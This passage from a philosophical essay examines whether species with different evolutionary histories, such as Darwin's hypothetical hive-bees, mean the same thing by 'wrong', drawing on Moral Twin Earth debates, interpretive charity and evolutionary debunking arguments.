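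Richard Boyd applied this idea to moral words. On his theory, roughly, "good" refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include rough methods for recognising clear cases and a habit of deferring to experts. A property connected to a word in this way "causally regulates" its use. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons call the resulting view causal semantic naturalism. In their formulation, quoted in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (Dowell 2014), each moral term refers to the one natural property that causally regulates its use by humans, and does so in every possible world.

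Now extend the theory to other species. Suppose that a property H regulates our use of "wrong" and a property B regulates the hive-bee people's use of their corresponding word. For the sake of the example, let H be causing avoidable death or suffering, and let B be weakening the hive. Then:

- "Killing the brothers is wrong", said by a human, is true if and only if the killing has H.
- "Killing the brothers is not wrong", said by a hive-bee person, is true if and only if the killing lacks B.

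Suppose humans use "wrong" for one property, H, and intelligent bees use it for another, B. Killing idle males in autumn has H but lacks B. If a human says the killing is wrong and a bee says it isn't, both statements are true and the speakers are talking past each other. If two species evolved to be upset by different things, they will probably call different things wrong, and different properties may regulate how they use the word.

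The inference isn't automatic, because a community can be badly mistaken about the property that regulates its word. Boyd held that Newtonians were talking about mass and energy even though they were deeply wrong about space and time. The hive-bee people could likewise be wrong about H, but only if H, rather than B, regulates their word.

### Water and Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam supported the causal theory with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Putnam thought that visitors from Earth would eventually report that "water" means XYZ on Twin Earth. Few people think that an Earthling who says "water is H₂O" would be disagreeing with a Twin Earthling who says "water is not H₂O".

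Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, and in several related papers, used a parallel story *against* causal semantic naturalism. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, sets it out in detail:

1. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and its people have words that sound like our moral words.
2. They use "good", "right" and "wrong" as we do, to judge actions and people and to reason about well-being. They usually act on these judgments.
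3. On Earth, a consequentialist property regulates the use of these words. We can take it to be, roughly, producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth a deontological property does so, such as conforming to a rule that one could will everyone to follow.
4. The cause is a difference in temperament between the two species. Twin Earthlings feel guilt more intensely than we do, and sympathy less.

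Suppose an Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. Causal semantic naturalism implies that they mean different things by "right" and that both may be speaking truly. But Horgan and Timmons think we naturally take them to disagree. If they do disagree, and disagreeing requires them to mean the same thing by "right", then causal semantic naturalism is false.

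Freiman illustrates the contrast with a visitor from Earth. She stops insisting that water is H₂O there once she learns that XYZ regulates the local use of "water", but she goes on insisting that people should maximise happiness even after she learns that a deontological property regulates the local use of "right". Horgan and Timmons believe that almost any theory on which moral properties are natural faces the same problem. Such a theory either leaves the reference of "right" indeterminate or singles out one property for the word to refer to, in which case we can imagine a twin planet on which the theory singles out a different one.

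Horgan and Timmons's case matters for the argument from evolution because their twins differ from us in their moral sentiments, which is where evolution would produce a difference. If we are right to see a disagreement between us and the twins, then two species can have different moral sentiments and still mean the same thing by "wrong". But the twins are human in nearly every other way, so we can't assume that a judgment about them also applies to Pentars.

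One reply is that the twins can disagree even if their words refer to different properties, because disagreement depends on what speakers are *using* their words to talk about. Geirsson gives the example of a party guest who says that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. The guest means Phil, whose martini glass contains water, but his words describe someone standing behind Phil. If you reply that Phil isn't that tall, you and the guest still disagree about Phil's height.

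This is surely true of Phil, but both guests can see him. It is harder to say what the inhabitants of the two planets are both referring to when they use the word "right". They can both point to a particular act, but they need some shared idea of rightness to dispute whether the act is right.

### Following the twins to the end of inquiry

Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* that the story leaves out too much for us to trust our reaction to it. On Boyd's theory, the two planets' words can refer to different properties only if their moral practices differ. If the difference is small, it would be odd for it to give the twins' words another referent, since Horgan and Timmons grant, for the sake of argument, that a single property regulates the moral words of all humans, whose moral opinions vary far more. If the difference is large, Merli expects our sense that the twins mean what we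 mean to weaken.

Merli also thinks that reference should depend on the moral theory a community would reach after ideal inquiry, not on its current opinions. He suspects that few theories would survive such inquiry, because views that mix consequentialist and deontological ideas tend to fail under scrutiny. Many different starting points might therefore lead to the same theory. If the two planets would still reach different theories, our idealised selves would already have considered the twins' theory, with every argument for it, and rejected it. Merli expects these idealised selves to conclude that the twins are talking about something else, and he thinks we should accept their judgment over our first impression.

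That last step is doubtful. People often understand a rival view thoroughly, reject it, and still think its defenders are wrong about the same question. The idealisation is also a problem. If it consists only of learning the facts and becoming consistent, agents with different starting points can end up with different but coherent views, as the hive-bee people very likely would. If it also includes adopting the *right* starting points, a naturalist has to say which natural fact makes ours right and the bees' wrong.

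Merli has a fallback for cases in which the two sides don't converge. He suggests that a moral judgment describes a natural property, but that the final decision about what to do, "the last ought before action", expresses a commitment rather than a description. Earthlings and twins could then mean different things by "morally right" and still be in conflict about what to do. On this proposal, a human and a hive-bee person have a practical disagreement but not a moral one.

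Väyrynen argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's own theory may handle the case without any such addition. On that theory, "good" refers to goodness only if at least some people, in ordinary circumstances, can find out fairly reliably what is good. According to Väyrynen, if people on both planets would come to use "good" in the same way by continuing to reason without bias, then a single property was very probably regulating the word all along, and Boyd can agree that the twins mean what we mean.

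Suppose instead that the two planets would continue to use "good" differently. Then people on at least one planet are failing to learn about goodness, and Väyrynen thinks there must be an explanation. The word might play a different role there, the people might have started with too many false beliefs, or their methods of moral reasoning might be less reliable. He argues that in each case it is no longer clear that "good" refers to the same thing on both planets, and Horgan and Timmons need this to be clear. He also notes that Earthlings in Putnam's story never encounter XYZ, whereas people on both moral planets encounter plenty of acts that both maximise happiness and conform to rules that everyone could follow.

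Väyrynen considers the objection that the inhabitants of both planets might improve their judgments about these overlapping cases while still differing on the rest. He answers that they would disagree even about the overlapping cases. Those on one planet would say that a particular act of generosity would not be good if it failed to maximise happiness, and those on the other would deny this. At least one group would therefore be missing some truths about goodness, which returns us to the case in which their uses continue to differ.

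Väyrynen's argument is a good defence of Boyd, but it doesn't establish that radically different agents disagree. If unbiased reasoning would never lead us and the hive-bee people to agree, the argument leaves it unclear whether we mean the same thing, and Boyd's theory allows that we don't. The argument also measures reliability by how well each side finds out about "moral goodness". The bees might be just as reliable about the property that regulates *their* word, which they would call goodness. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several other critics recommend that realists simply accept that the twins don't disagree.

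### Good humans and good bees

Freiman thinks we disagree with the twins, but not with species that are less like us. He starts from Peter Geach's distinction between two kinds of adjective. A gold doubloon is both gold and a doubloon, but a big ant is only big *for an ant*. Geach thought that "good" works like "big", so that nothing is just good. A cactus can be a good present for a detested mother-in-law because it is diseased, but that doesn't make it a good cactus.

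On this Aristotelian view, a morally good human is one who is good *as a human being*, which depends on what is characteristic of human life. The twins resemble us closely enough for "good human being" to refer to the same thing on both planets. They feel somewhat more guilt and less sympathy than we do, but humans already vary in both. If Earthlings and twins give different accounts of a good human being, at least one side is mistaken. Freiman compares the two sides to groups of zoologists who disagree about whether good lions have sharp claws.

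Freiman then imagines that evolution on the other planet had produced something like worker ants that can reason. They treat kin and non-kin alike, care nothing for their own lives, and want only what their group wants. He accepts that "good human being" would refer to something different there, and he finds this no more troubling than the fact that a good lion differs from a good elephant.

Freiman's ants are very close to Darwin's hive-bees, so his view implies the same conclusion about the hive-bees as the argument from evolution, but without a difference in the meaning of "good". A hive-bee person who says that good sisters kill their brothers means by "good" what we mean, but she is assessing bees and we are assessing humans. So two parties can mean the same thing by a moral word and still be addressing different questions.

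The view has trouble with disputes that are not about whether somebody is a good member of her kind. A human visitor might accept that the workers are excellent hive-bee people and still ask whether anyone should save the brothers, and she and the workers could give opposite answers. Geach would object to some ways of putting the question, since he thought it made no sense to call an event good or bad without saying what it was good or bad as. But the visitor can ask what to do about the brothers without calling anything good or bad.

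### Can we judge a language that we don't speak?

These replies all give some weight to our sense that the twins disagree with us, or at least try to explain it. Dowell argues that this judgment is not evidence of what "right" means, because it concerns an invented language that none of us can speak.

Dowell holds that a theory of meaning is an empirical theory that explains how people use a language to communicate, coordinate and collect information. On this view, understanding a word means being able to use it for these purposes, which children can do very early. By the end of high school, an average child has learned about sixty thousand words, many of them after one hearing. A blind child who knows water only by its taste and feel, and only from bathtubs and sippy cups, can ask for a drink without knowing what would count as water on another planet. To judge Moral Twin Earth, a speaker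 would have to know which similarities between English and an unknown language make two words mean the same. Nobody thinks that understanding "elm" requires this knowledge, and Dowell sees no reason to think that understanding "right" does.

Her positive proposal draws on Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. The splash means danger, even though most splashes are false alarms, because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. On this theory, a signal's meaning depends on the history that has kept it in use, which its users may know nothing about. If moral words work this way, then two words that track different properties in a story also differ in meaning there, whatever readers feel about it.

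Dowell's criticism would also apply to the surveys about Pentars, to the extent that anyone uses them to work out what "wrong" means. It removes one piece of evidence against the causal theory of moral terms, but it doesn't support the theory, and it leaves open whether "wrong" works like "water".

Dowell says Putnam's case escapes the criticism because we only have to use our own word "water" to say whether XYZ is water. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, therefore devised moral cases that we also judge using our own words, with no second speaker to disagree with.

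In the first case, you wake up in a hospital bed after a spaceship crash. An alien nurse explains that you come from one of two nearly identical planets, but nobody knows which. She asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. You say it would be wrong. She tells you that people on D-Earth agree with you, because treating others as ends in themselves regulates their moral concepts. On C-Earth, overall happiness regulates people's moral concepts, and they think you should push him. The crash may have scrambled the part of your brain that makes moral judgments. Then investigators find out you are from C-Earth.

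On the causal theory, you have just learned that pushing the man is right. Sinhababu thinks you would not accept this, and that what regulates moral concepts in your community doesn't settle whether pushing him is right. You would respond differently with other words. If you had said that water is H₂O and then learned that XYZ regulates "water" on your home planet, you would accept that water is XYZ. If you had identified a short man in a photograph as your friend Ben and then learned that your use of "Ben" goes back to a tall man, you would accept that Ben is the tall one.

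Dowell's point about invented languages doesn't apply here, since you only have to decide what is right. Replacing causal regulation with Millikan's kind of history doesn't help either, because the nurse could tell you that history and you could still think your planet had inherited a mistake. Merli's distinction doesn't help, for a similar reason. You would have to think that pushing the man is morally right but that you don't care much about morality, and Sinhababu objects that this gives up your moral belief too quickly. For utilitarian readers, who may not mind giving it up, he suggests K-Earth, where the regulating property makes "right" apply to killing strangers.

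In the second case, you live on a planet like ours and fear that sexist, classist and racist influences will turn out to be the strongest regulators of its moral concepts over its whole history. You wonder whether sexism, classism and racism would then be right. The causal theory implies that they would, but Sinhababu expects his readers to say no.

He relies on readers' agreement rather than a survey, but the cases are persuasive and easy to adapt to evolution. If the nurse said that you were a hive-bee person whose injury had left you with human scruples, you would learn something surprising about your ancestors, but you would hardly conclude that you ought to kill your brothers. This counts against any theory on which a species' history fixes what its members mean by "wrong".

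The nurse case counts less against Yudkowsky's theory, which ties "right" to the speaker's own idealised morality, because the nurse has told you only about your community. A harder test for Yudkowsky would be a nurse who scanned your brain and reported that, after perfect reflection, you would approve of killing strangers. Many people would find this frightening and would not feel that it settled whether killing strangers is right.

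### The job that the word does

If causal history doesn't make a word mean "wrong", perhaps the way people use it does. This is the idea behind conceptual-role semantics, which works well for a word like "and". Suppose speakers of an unknown language use a certain word to join pairs of sentences. If they always infer each sentence from the joined pair, and accept the joined pair whenever they accept both sentences, the word means "and", no matter which sentences they tend to join.

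On a similar account, a word is moral if it guides action and blame as our word "wrong" does. People who apply it to something they are about to do normally hold back. If they do it anyway, they feel guilty or try to make amends, and they blame others who do it. This role doesn't specify which acts the word applies to. Hare's view of "good" as a word for commending was an early theory of this type, and Ralph Wedgwood has since developed one explicitly in terms of conceptual roles. Dowell lists both among the philosophers who count fit with our judgments about rival communities in favour of their theories.

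Suppose the Pentars have a word, "zek", which they apply to breaking up a pentagon or wasting metal that could have become one, but not to killing a child. On this account, "zek" means "wrong" if the Pentars hold back from zek acts, shun those who commit them and build extra pentagons to make up for their own lapses. A human and a Pentar then genuinely disagree about whether killing a child is wrong, and they could disagree about any number of other acts. But if "zek" appears only in inventory reports, as "below target" might in a factory, it doesn't mean "wrong", however much the Pentars care about pentagons.

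A lot therefore depends on how much psychology the role includes. Pentars that feel no pain have no word for "wrong" if guilt has to hurt, but they might have one if making amends is enough. According to Elliott and Isserow, Horgan and Timmons think it is chauvinistic to define moral words by the moral outlook of ordinary humans, because such a definition could imply that aliens have no moral concepts at all. But a very undemanding role has the opposite problem, because if a word is moral whenever it settles what its user will do, the paperclip machine's "should" is moral too.

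The account must also explain how a role picks out a property. If any two words with the same role had to apply to the same acts, whatever their users thought, then either the Pentars or we would be mistaken about killing children. But perhaps two words could share a role and still apply to different acts. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, describes the problem this would cause. Someone might know that she ought to do one thing and that she ought* to do another, where "ought*" expresses an alternative to our concept. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could be in this position and, as *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out, would still have to decide which kind of knowledge to consult. She could translate every word on both planets correctly and still not know what to do.

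### Finding other people mostly right

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson approached meaning by considering how someone could interpret a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences people accept and in what circumstances. But whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what he believes, and she can't work out either without the other. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right by her own standards and looks for meanings that would make them so.

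We do this in everyday life too. In another of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". The two kinds of boat look much alike, but the smaller mast is in a slightly different place. If he can see the boat clearly, you will probably conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, not that he has a strange false belief about the mast. A disagreement about something makes sense only against a background of agreement about it. Davidson later extended charity from beliefs to values.

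Suppose an interpreter has recorded Pentar verdicts on a hundred acts. (The figures are invented.) If she translates "zek" as "wrong", she will consider 30 of the verdicts true. If she translates it as "reduces the number of pentagons", she will consider 97 true. Charity favours the second translation, which limits moral disagreement because the Pentars are then not denying that killing a child is wrong. On the conceptual-role account, the same Pentars could mean "wrong" by "zek", and so be denying this, if they use the word to guide action and blame.

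But charity requires more than counting how many of the speakers' verdicts a translation makes true. Suppose the hive-bee people have a word for acts that go against duty. Translating it as "wrong" makes 85 of their verdicts true, and translating it as "bad for the hive" makes 95 true. If the translation that made more verdicts true were always correct, almost no two societies could disagree about morality, because "forbidden by our customs" would usually fit each society's verdicts better than "wrong". An interpreter also has to make sense of the speakers' mistakes and doubts. If the hive-bee people have a separate phrase for "bad for the hive", and argue about whether acts that are bad for the hive are always against duty, it would be strange to translate both expressions the same way.

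This turns Moore's observation into a practical test, which we could also try on the Pentars. If they ever wonder whether an act that results in fewer pentagons is really zek, the translation that made 97 verdicts true begins to look mistaken, though that doesn't make "wrong" the right translation.

Davidson's extension of charity to values is open to question. Bostrom's machine shares none of our basic values, but we can understand it quite well. We assume that it has largely true beliefs about steel, watch what it does with the steel, and conclude that it wants paperclips. Agreement about facts seems to be enough to work out what it wants. Charity makes it difficult to translate a Pentar word as "wrong", but it doesn't follow that the Pentars have no values or that we couldn't discover them.

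A milder principle would allow more moral disagreement. Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should attribute to people the beliefs, including mistaken ones, that the interpreters would have had in their place. On this principle, a human who thinks she would have approved of killing brothers if she had grown up in a hive has less reason to retranslate the bees' word.

| Evaluator | Does its word play the role of "wrong"? | Does charity favour translating it as "wrong"? |
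|---|---|---|
| Person from Moral Twin Earth | Yes | Yes |
| Hive-bee person | Yes | Probably |
| Pentar that blames and makes amends | Probably | Probably not |
| Pentar that only counts pentagons | No | No |
| Paperclip machine | Only if the role is very undemanding | No |

Moral Twin Earth can't decide between the two accounts, as the first row shows. The twins' words have the same role as ours and their verdicts largely overlap with ours, so either account can explain why we take them to disagree with us. A Pentar that blames and makes amends is a better test because its words have the same role as ours without the overlap in verdicts. The surveys can't provide that test because they didn't specify whether Pentars blame anyone.

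Neither account helps the argument from evolution in the case of the hive-bee people. They share our practices of duty and remorse, which is enough for them to mean the same thing by "wrong" on the conceptual-role account. They may also agree with us about caring for the young, sharing food and defending the group, and charity allows a sharp disagreement about brothers when so much else is agreed. If both accounts support a probability closer to 0.9 that we share a question with them, instead of the 0.6 invented earlier, the chance of genuine disagreement rises from 0.42 to 0.63. Charity lowers this second factor as conflicts of value multiply, but one conflict over a basic value is enough to raise the first factor, and it takes many more to stop a word from meaning "wrong".

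## Whether disagreement with our evolutionary counterparts should trouble us

If the hive-bee people do mean what we mean by "wrong", we still have to worry that we would have shared their view if our ancestors had lived in hives. Although the hive-bee people are imaginary, several philosophers have turned this worry into an argument against trusting our moral beliefs.

### The moral lottery

Sharon Street gave the best-known argument of this kind in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Applied to morality, it goes roughly like this:

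1. Natural selection had a great influence on what humans value.
2. Moral truths hold whatever anyone values, as objectivists believe.
3. Selection either pushed human values towards those truths or did not.
4. If it did not, our values could match the moral truths only by a remarkable coincidence, so most of our moral beliefs are probably false.
5. If it did, our ancestors must have left more offspring because they recognised moral truths. But there is a better scientific explanation. Parents who valued their children looked after them, and more of those children survived, whether or not parents really ought to look after their children.
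6. So objectivists have to accept either that we are probably wrong about most of morality or a poor scientific explanation.

Street avoids scepticism by rejecting step 2. She thinks that moral truths depend on what we value. If they do, it is no coincidence that many of our moral beliefs are true.

She also points out that humans could make many evaluative judgments that they don't, such as that infanticide is laudable, that plants are more valuable than people, or that we have a reason to scream at anything purple. In later work she compares objectivists to people with a lottery ticket. If only one set of judgments is true, and evolution could have given us any of the others, objectivists need some reason to think that ours is the true one. Ours might be true even if they have no such reason. As the philosopher Shafer-Landau says, somebody could also guess the number of fish in the sea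 correctly, but we shouldn't trust beliefs that could be true only by luck.

The comparison makes individual moral beliefs look less reliable than they are. Suppose morality consisted of three yes-or-no questions, and evolution was equally likely to give a species any of the eight possible sets of answers. The chance that all our answers were right would be 1/8, but the chance that any given answer was right would be 1/2. With thirty questions, the chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a billion, but the chance for each answer would still be 1/2. Nobody should expect to be right about all of morality, so the low chance of that isn't very alarming. The 1/2 chance for each answer is still troubling, because a belief that is no more reliable than a coin toss isn't knowledge.

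It is also doubtful that every answer is equally likely. Mogensen (2014) argues in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* that the charge of coincidence depends on an assumption like this, which runs into trouble when there are infinitely many possibilities. He concludes that there is nothing objectionable in supposing that the beliefs selection favoured happen to be true.

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, examines the argument that science gives us good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, and that we should therefore revise or abandon them. An evolutionary explanation that doesn't mention moral truth may not be enough to give us that reason, but disagreement might be, since at least one side of a genuine disagreement has to be wrong. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, thinks that Street's argument already depends on disagreement,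 although its defenders rarely say so. If the different moral beliefs that evolution could have produced didn't conflict, they could all be true.

### Counterparts who seem as well placed as we are

In *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, Bogardus rejects most arguments from evolution against moral realism but defends one, which he calls the Argument from Symmetry. If our species had evolved elsewhere, as it easily could have, we would have formed our moral beliefs by the same method, but they might well have contradicted our current ones. Our counterparts in that scenario would have evidence of the same type and quality as ours, so we have no obvious reason to think that we are the ones who got morality right.

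Bogardus thinks this disagreement should worry only naturalists, who hold roughly that the natural world is all there is. He says they can abandon moral realism, abandon naturalism, or accept a form of rationalism that he thinks doesn't fit with naturalism. Rationalism would help because the argument applies only if moral judgments rely on something like sentiments, which a different evolutionary history could have changed. A person who grasped moral truths directly by reason would presumably not rely on sentiments in this way.

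Mogensen thinks the problem is a clash of intuitions that nothing can settle. He compares human morality to a whale's tail, which is horizontal because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. A fish's vertical tail would work just as well in the sea. Some of our moral beliefs may likewise depend on which apes we descend from.

This kind of accident is often harmless. In one of Mogensen's examples, a man studies probability to impress a woman who is an expert on it. He would have had worse intuitions about probability if he hadn't fallen in love, but he has no reason to distrust the ones he has. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had more reason to worry. He accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, as his teachers at Oxford did, and realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard. Unlike the man in love, who knows that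 he would have been less competent if he had stayed single, Cohen had no reason to think that Harvard would have made him a worse philosopher.

Mogensen adapts a story about eighteen people splitting a restaurant bill to show that disagreement can matter even when nobody actually disagrees. You work out that each person owes $43. Your seventeen companions, who are all experts in mental arithmetic, get $45, so you should doubt your answer. Now suppose you had foreseen this and used a ray gun to make them all agree with you before they finished calculating. Nobody would disagree with you, but you should doubt your answer just as much, because the reason they agree has nothing to do with the bill. Mogensen thinks we face no disagreement from our evolutionary counterparts for an equally irrelevant reason, which is that no distantly related species happened to develop a morality.

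If we have to take our evolutionary counterparts' intuitions into account, we also have to decide how much weight to give them. Mogensen starts from the fact that we trust our own moral intuitions without first checking that they are reliable. If you read about a runaway trolley and turning it seems permissible, but seems wrong when you come back from getting a glass of water, you should suspend judgment rather than side with your current intuition.

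Mogensen argues that it would be just as arbitrary to give an intuition extra weight because it is yours. Imagine that surgeons are about to transplant half of your brain into another body, and you know that the resulting person will think it permissible to turn the trolley. On one view of personal identity, that person will be you only if nobody also successfully transplants the other half. But it would be bizarre if news of a second transplant changed how much weight the intuition deserves. He concludes that other people's moral intuitions deserve the same initial trust as our own, and that when they conflict with ours, we have a reason to suspend judgment.

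The argument about identity is better than the comparison with the restaurant. In the restaurant, you know what your companions would have said and that they are good at arithmetic. But we don't know which other animals might have developed a morality or what they would have believed, and we can imagine species that agree with us as easily as species that don't. Mogensen accepts that the mere possibility of disagreement is no reason for concern. The bees are therefore a problem only if we can learn from biology that intelligent hive animals *would* approve of killing their brothers. Darwin thought there could hardly be a doubt that they would, but this was a conjecture.

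Even if the argument works, it doesn't threaten all of morality. Mogensen suggests that our beliefs about property, equality, autonomy and duties to relatives may depend on our ancestry. Our belief in universal benevolence might not depend on it, because perhaps every morality has to include some benevolence, and reflection would then tend to extend it to everyone. He calls this speculative.

### Klenk's dilemma

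Klenk tries to show that our counterparts give us no reason to doubt our most basic moral beliefs. He assumes for the sake of argument that we should become less confident when an epistemic peer disagrees with us, and that imaginary disagreements can count. In the narrow sense, your peers on a question are those who have equally good evidence and handle it equally well. In the broad sense, they are those who are equally likely to be right. The argument is:

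1. An imaginary disagreement should trouble us only if it is with a peer, in the narrow or the broad sense.
2. In nearby evolutionary histories, our counterparts do not disagree with us about basic moral beliefs.
3. In remote evolutionary histories, our counterparts may disagree with us about them, but they are not our peers in either sense.
4. So our evolutionary history gives us no disagreement that should trouble us.

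Klenk supports the first premise with an example in which two experts settle a dispute by finding new evidence. We can still imagine a third expert who rejects that evidence, and a fourth who rejects whatever would answer the third. If disagreement with all these imaginary experts counted, nobody could justifiably believe anything. Counting only disagreement with peers excludes at least some of these experts.

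For the second premise, Klenk calls a history "nearby" if our counterparts in it resemble some human society that ethnographers have described. He thinks all such societies accept certain moral platitudes, and cites work on cooperation by Curry and his colleagues as evidence. As examples of beliefs that objectivists defend, he lists the claims that survival is at least somewhat good, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and that we have rights because we are reflective beings. If every human society accepts the platitudes, our nearby counterparts probably do too.

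The third premise needs more argument. For the narrow sense of "peer", Klenk compares what shaped our counterparts' moral intuitions (the input) with the moral beliefs they ended up with (the output).

| Case | Input compared with ours | Output compared with ours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Agreement |
| 2 | Different | Same | Agreement |
| 3 | Same | Different | Chance, or a difference in meaning |
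| 4 | Different | Different | Disagreement, but not between narrow peers |

The hive-bee people belong in case 4. Their history gave them different intuitions, so a worker who thinks about killing her brothers may feel the satisfaction of doing her duty, where a human would feel horror. Klenk counts intuitions as moral evidence, so the bees and humans have different evidence and are not peers in the narrow sense.

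Case 3 looks more threatening, because our counterparts would have the same evidence as we do and still reject our basic moral beliefs. Klenk gives two reasons not to worry. If the same input can lead to different beliefs, then moral beliefs are partly random, and nobody who thinks evolution explains our morality is committed to that. If it can't, the best explanation is that our counterparts use moral words differently, so we don't really disagree with them.

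Suppose the people of some distant planet have exactly our evolutionary and cultural history, and the same feelings about children. They say it is "right" to kill a healthy child for being unattractive. Since nothing in their past would explain such a belief, we have probably mistranslated the word. We have less reason to suspect a mistranslation with the hive-bee people, because their history explains why they would approve of something we find horrible.

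This is almost the reverse of the argument from evolution. Klenk suspects a difference in meaning when the origins are the same, and accepts a genuine disagreement when they differ. His reasoning makes some sense, since we need a difference in meaning to explain a strange verdict only when we have no other explanation. But a different history could produce both different intuitions and a different concept, and he doesn't rule this out for the bees. He says two parties disagree only if they understand the disputed claim in the same way, but he treats case 4 as a disagreement without checking that it meets this condition.

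### Are the hive-bee people our peers?

If people with different intuitions can't be peers, then no clash of intuitions is a disagreement between peers. Klenk considers two expert mathematicians who have opposite intuitions about Goldbach's conjecture. He accepts that they might not count as peers in the narrow sense, but says this would be a problem for the narrow definition rather than for his argument. But then, in his verdict on case 4, he only restates the conflict as a difference in evidence.

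Klenk also says in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the evidence is the fact that someone has an intuition, not the intuition itself. But a human and a hive-bee worker can share such facts. Once they have told each other how killing brothers seems to them, both know that it seems wrong to humans and right to bees, so their evidence no longer differs in this respect. To deny that they are peers, Klenk would have to say that having an intuition justifies a belief in a way that hearing about one cannot. The glass-of-water story counts against this, because an intuition you only remember having still seems to matter.

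In the broad sense, peers only have to be equally likely to be right. Klenk imagines a species, *Homo sapiens peregrinus*, that rejects all our basic moral beliefs. It might be as good as we are at physics and logic, but that wouldn't show that it is as good at ethics, just as skill at chess doesn't qualify someone for an ethics committee. We also can't assume that it forms moral beliefs by our method, because it disagrees with us so radically. If a friend said that your share of a $100 lunch was $444, you would suspect that she was joking rather than doing arithmetic. Klenk concludes that we have no reason to think Peregrinus is as likely as we are to be right.

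Peregrinus could say the same about us. Klenk can reply that he is defending beliefs he takes to be justified at the start, so he doesn't have to persuade Peregrinus. That seems fair against someone who shares none of our moral views, because we then have no independent basis for judging who is right.

But the hive-bee people probably share quite a few of our values, such as caring for the young. Klenk says we would have reason to trust Neanderthals' moral intuitions because they apparently had values like these, so by the same standard we have some reason to trust the bees'. He accepts that a species could agree with us enough to be our peer and still disagree about some basic moral matters. We might then have to suspend judgment on those matters, but not on the rest of morality, just as an unresolved dispute in physics is no reason to doubt all of physics.

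Someone could try to extend the doubt to all our basic moral beliefs by imagining several species. If one species rejected half of these beliefs and another rejected the other half, some peer would disagree with us about each of them. Klenk replies that basic moral beliefs are connected, so a species that rejected half of them would live so differently that it probably wouldn't accept the others. This is plausible for very different species, but he admits that it isn't conclusive. Even if he is right, he has defended only the claim that we know some moral truths, which may not include that it is wrong to kill one's brothers.

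### Nearby histories and easy platitudes

Klenk's second premise is close to true by definition. He defines the platitudes as moral beliefs that all actual humans accept, and nearby counterparts as those whose societies resemble actual human ones, so we should expect nearby counterparts to accept the platitudes. He admits he has no fully satisfactory account of what makes a history nearby.

Imagine that a species descended from gorilla-like apes has developed language and a conscience. Male gorillas that take over a group sometimes kill the previous male's infants, and these people believe that a new husband ought to do the same. If they resemble no society that ethnographers have described, their history counts as remote, even though our lineage and the gorillas' separated only about ten million years ago. They would probably agree with us about enough else to be good candidates for peers,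 but they would disagree with us about killing children. The most troubling counterparts may be those whose histories only just count as remote, and Klenk can answer the challenge they pose only by arguing that it undermines just the beliefs in dispute.

Mogensen's worry also does not depend on whether evolution could easily have gone differently. He thinks there is presumably no close possibility in which any of us belongs to a distantly related species, yet he still finds the clash of intuitions disturbing. In his view, why a disagreement is absent matters more than how easily it could have existed.

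The platitudes settle very little. "Pain is usually bad" leaves open whose pain matters and how much. A hive-bee worker could accept it, add that her brother's survival is somewhat good, and still think her duty to the hive outweighs both. Klenk is right that objectivists don't have to defend everything people believe, and a few justified beliefs are enough to show that some objective moral knowledge is possible. But an objectivist who says the bees are mistaken needs to know something they deny.

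It is also unclear whether every society accepts all of his examples. Curry and his colleagues did not test whether people everywhere think that pain is bad, let alone that we have rights because we are reflective beings.

Plakias (2022), in *Disagreement and Doubts About Darwinian Debunking*, argues against the sceptics that moral norms have differed so much between cultures and over time that evolution can't explain their content. She adds that ordinary moral judgments lack the kind of objectivity that some sceptics claim evolution gave them. If she is right, imagining a different evolutionary history tells us less about what we would have believed. However, the same variety could provide real disagreements to worry about, and Klenk's argument concerns only imaginary ones.

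### A lottery that everyone could win

The lottery requires disagreement that passes the contents test, not just a clash of attitudes. Dogramaci argues that, on two attractive accounts of what determines the content of our beliefs, we have no good reason to think we disagree with our counterparts in this way.

He calls the first account Truth-Max. On this account, the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible, within certain limits. Davidson's principle of charity and Boyd's causal theory are both versions of it. Applied to morality, Truth-Max favours a view that Dogramaci calls Conceptual Diversity, on which different communities have different moral concepts, and each community's concepts are true of the things it typically applies them to.

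Dogramaci gives the example of an Aztec who says it is permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, and an ancient Egyptian who says the heart must stay in the body. On his view, they have different concepts of permissibility, and both may be speaking truly. He compares this to how the Aztecs had true beliefs about avocados and none about olives, while the reverse was true of the Egyptians. Nobody thinks either people was lucky to be right about what it ate. The hive-bee people could likewise be right about what is permissible in their sense of the word, and we could be right in ours.

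Street and Gilbert Harman also interpret people in a way that makes most of their moral beliefs true, but they conclude that moral claims are relative to somebody's outlook. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people. Dogramaci avoids this result by distinguishing what determines a word's meaning from what a speaker uses the word to talk about. "Snow is white" is true partly because of what English words mean, but the sentence is about snow, not English. Similarly, our moral outlook helps determine what we mean by "reason", but when we say that Caligula has a reason to stop, we aren't talking about anyone's outlook, and the claim is true whatever he thinks.

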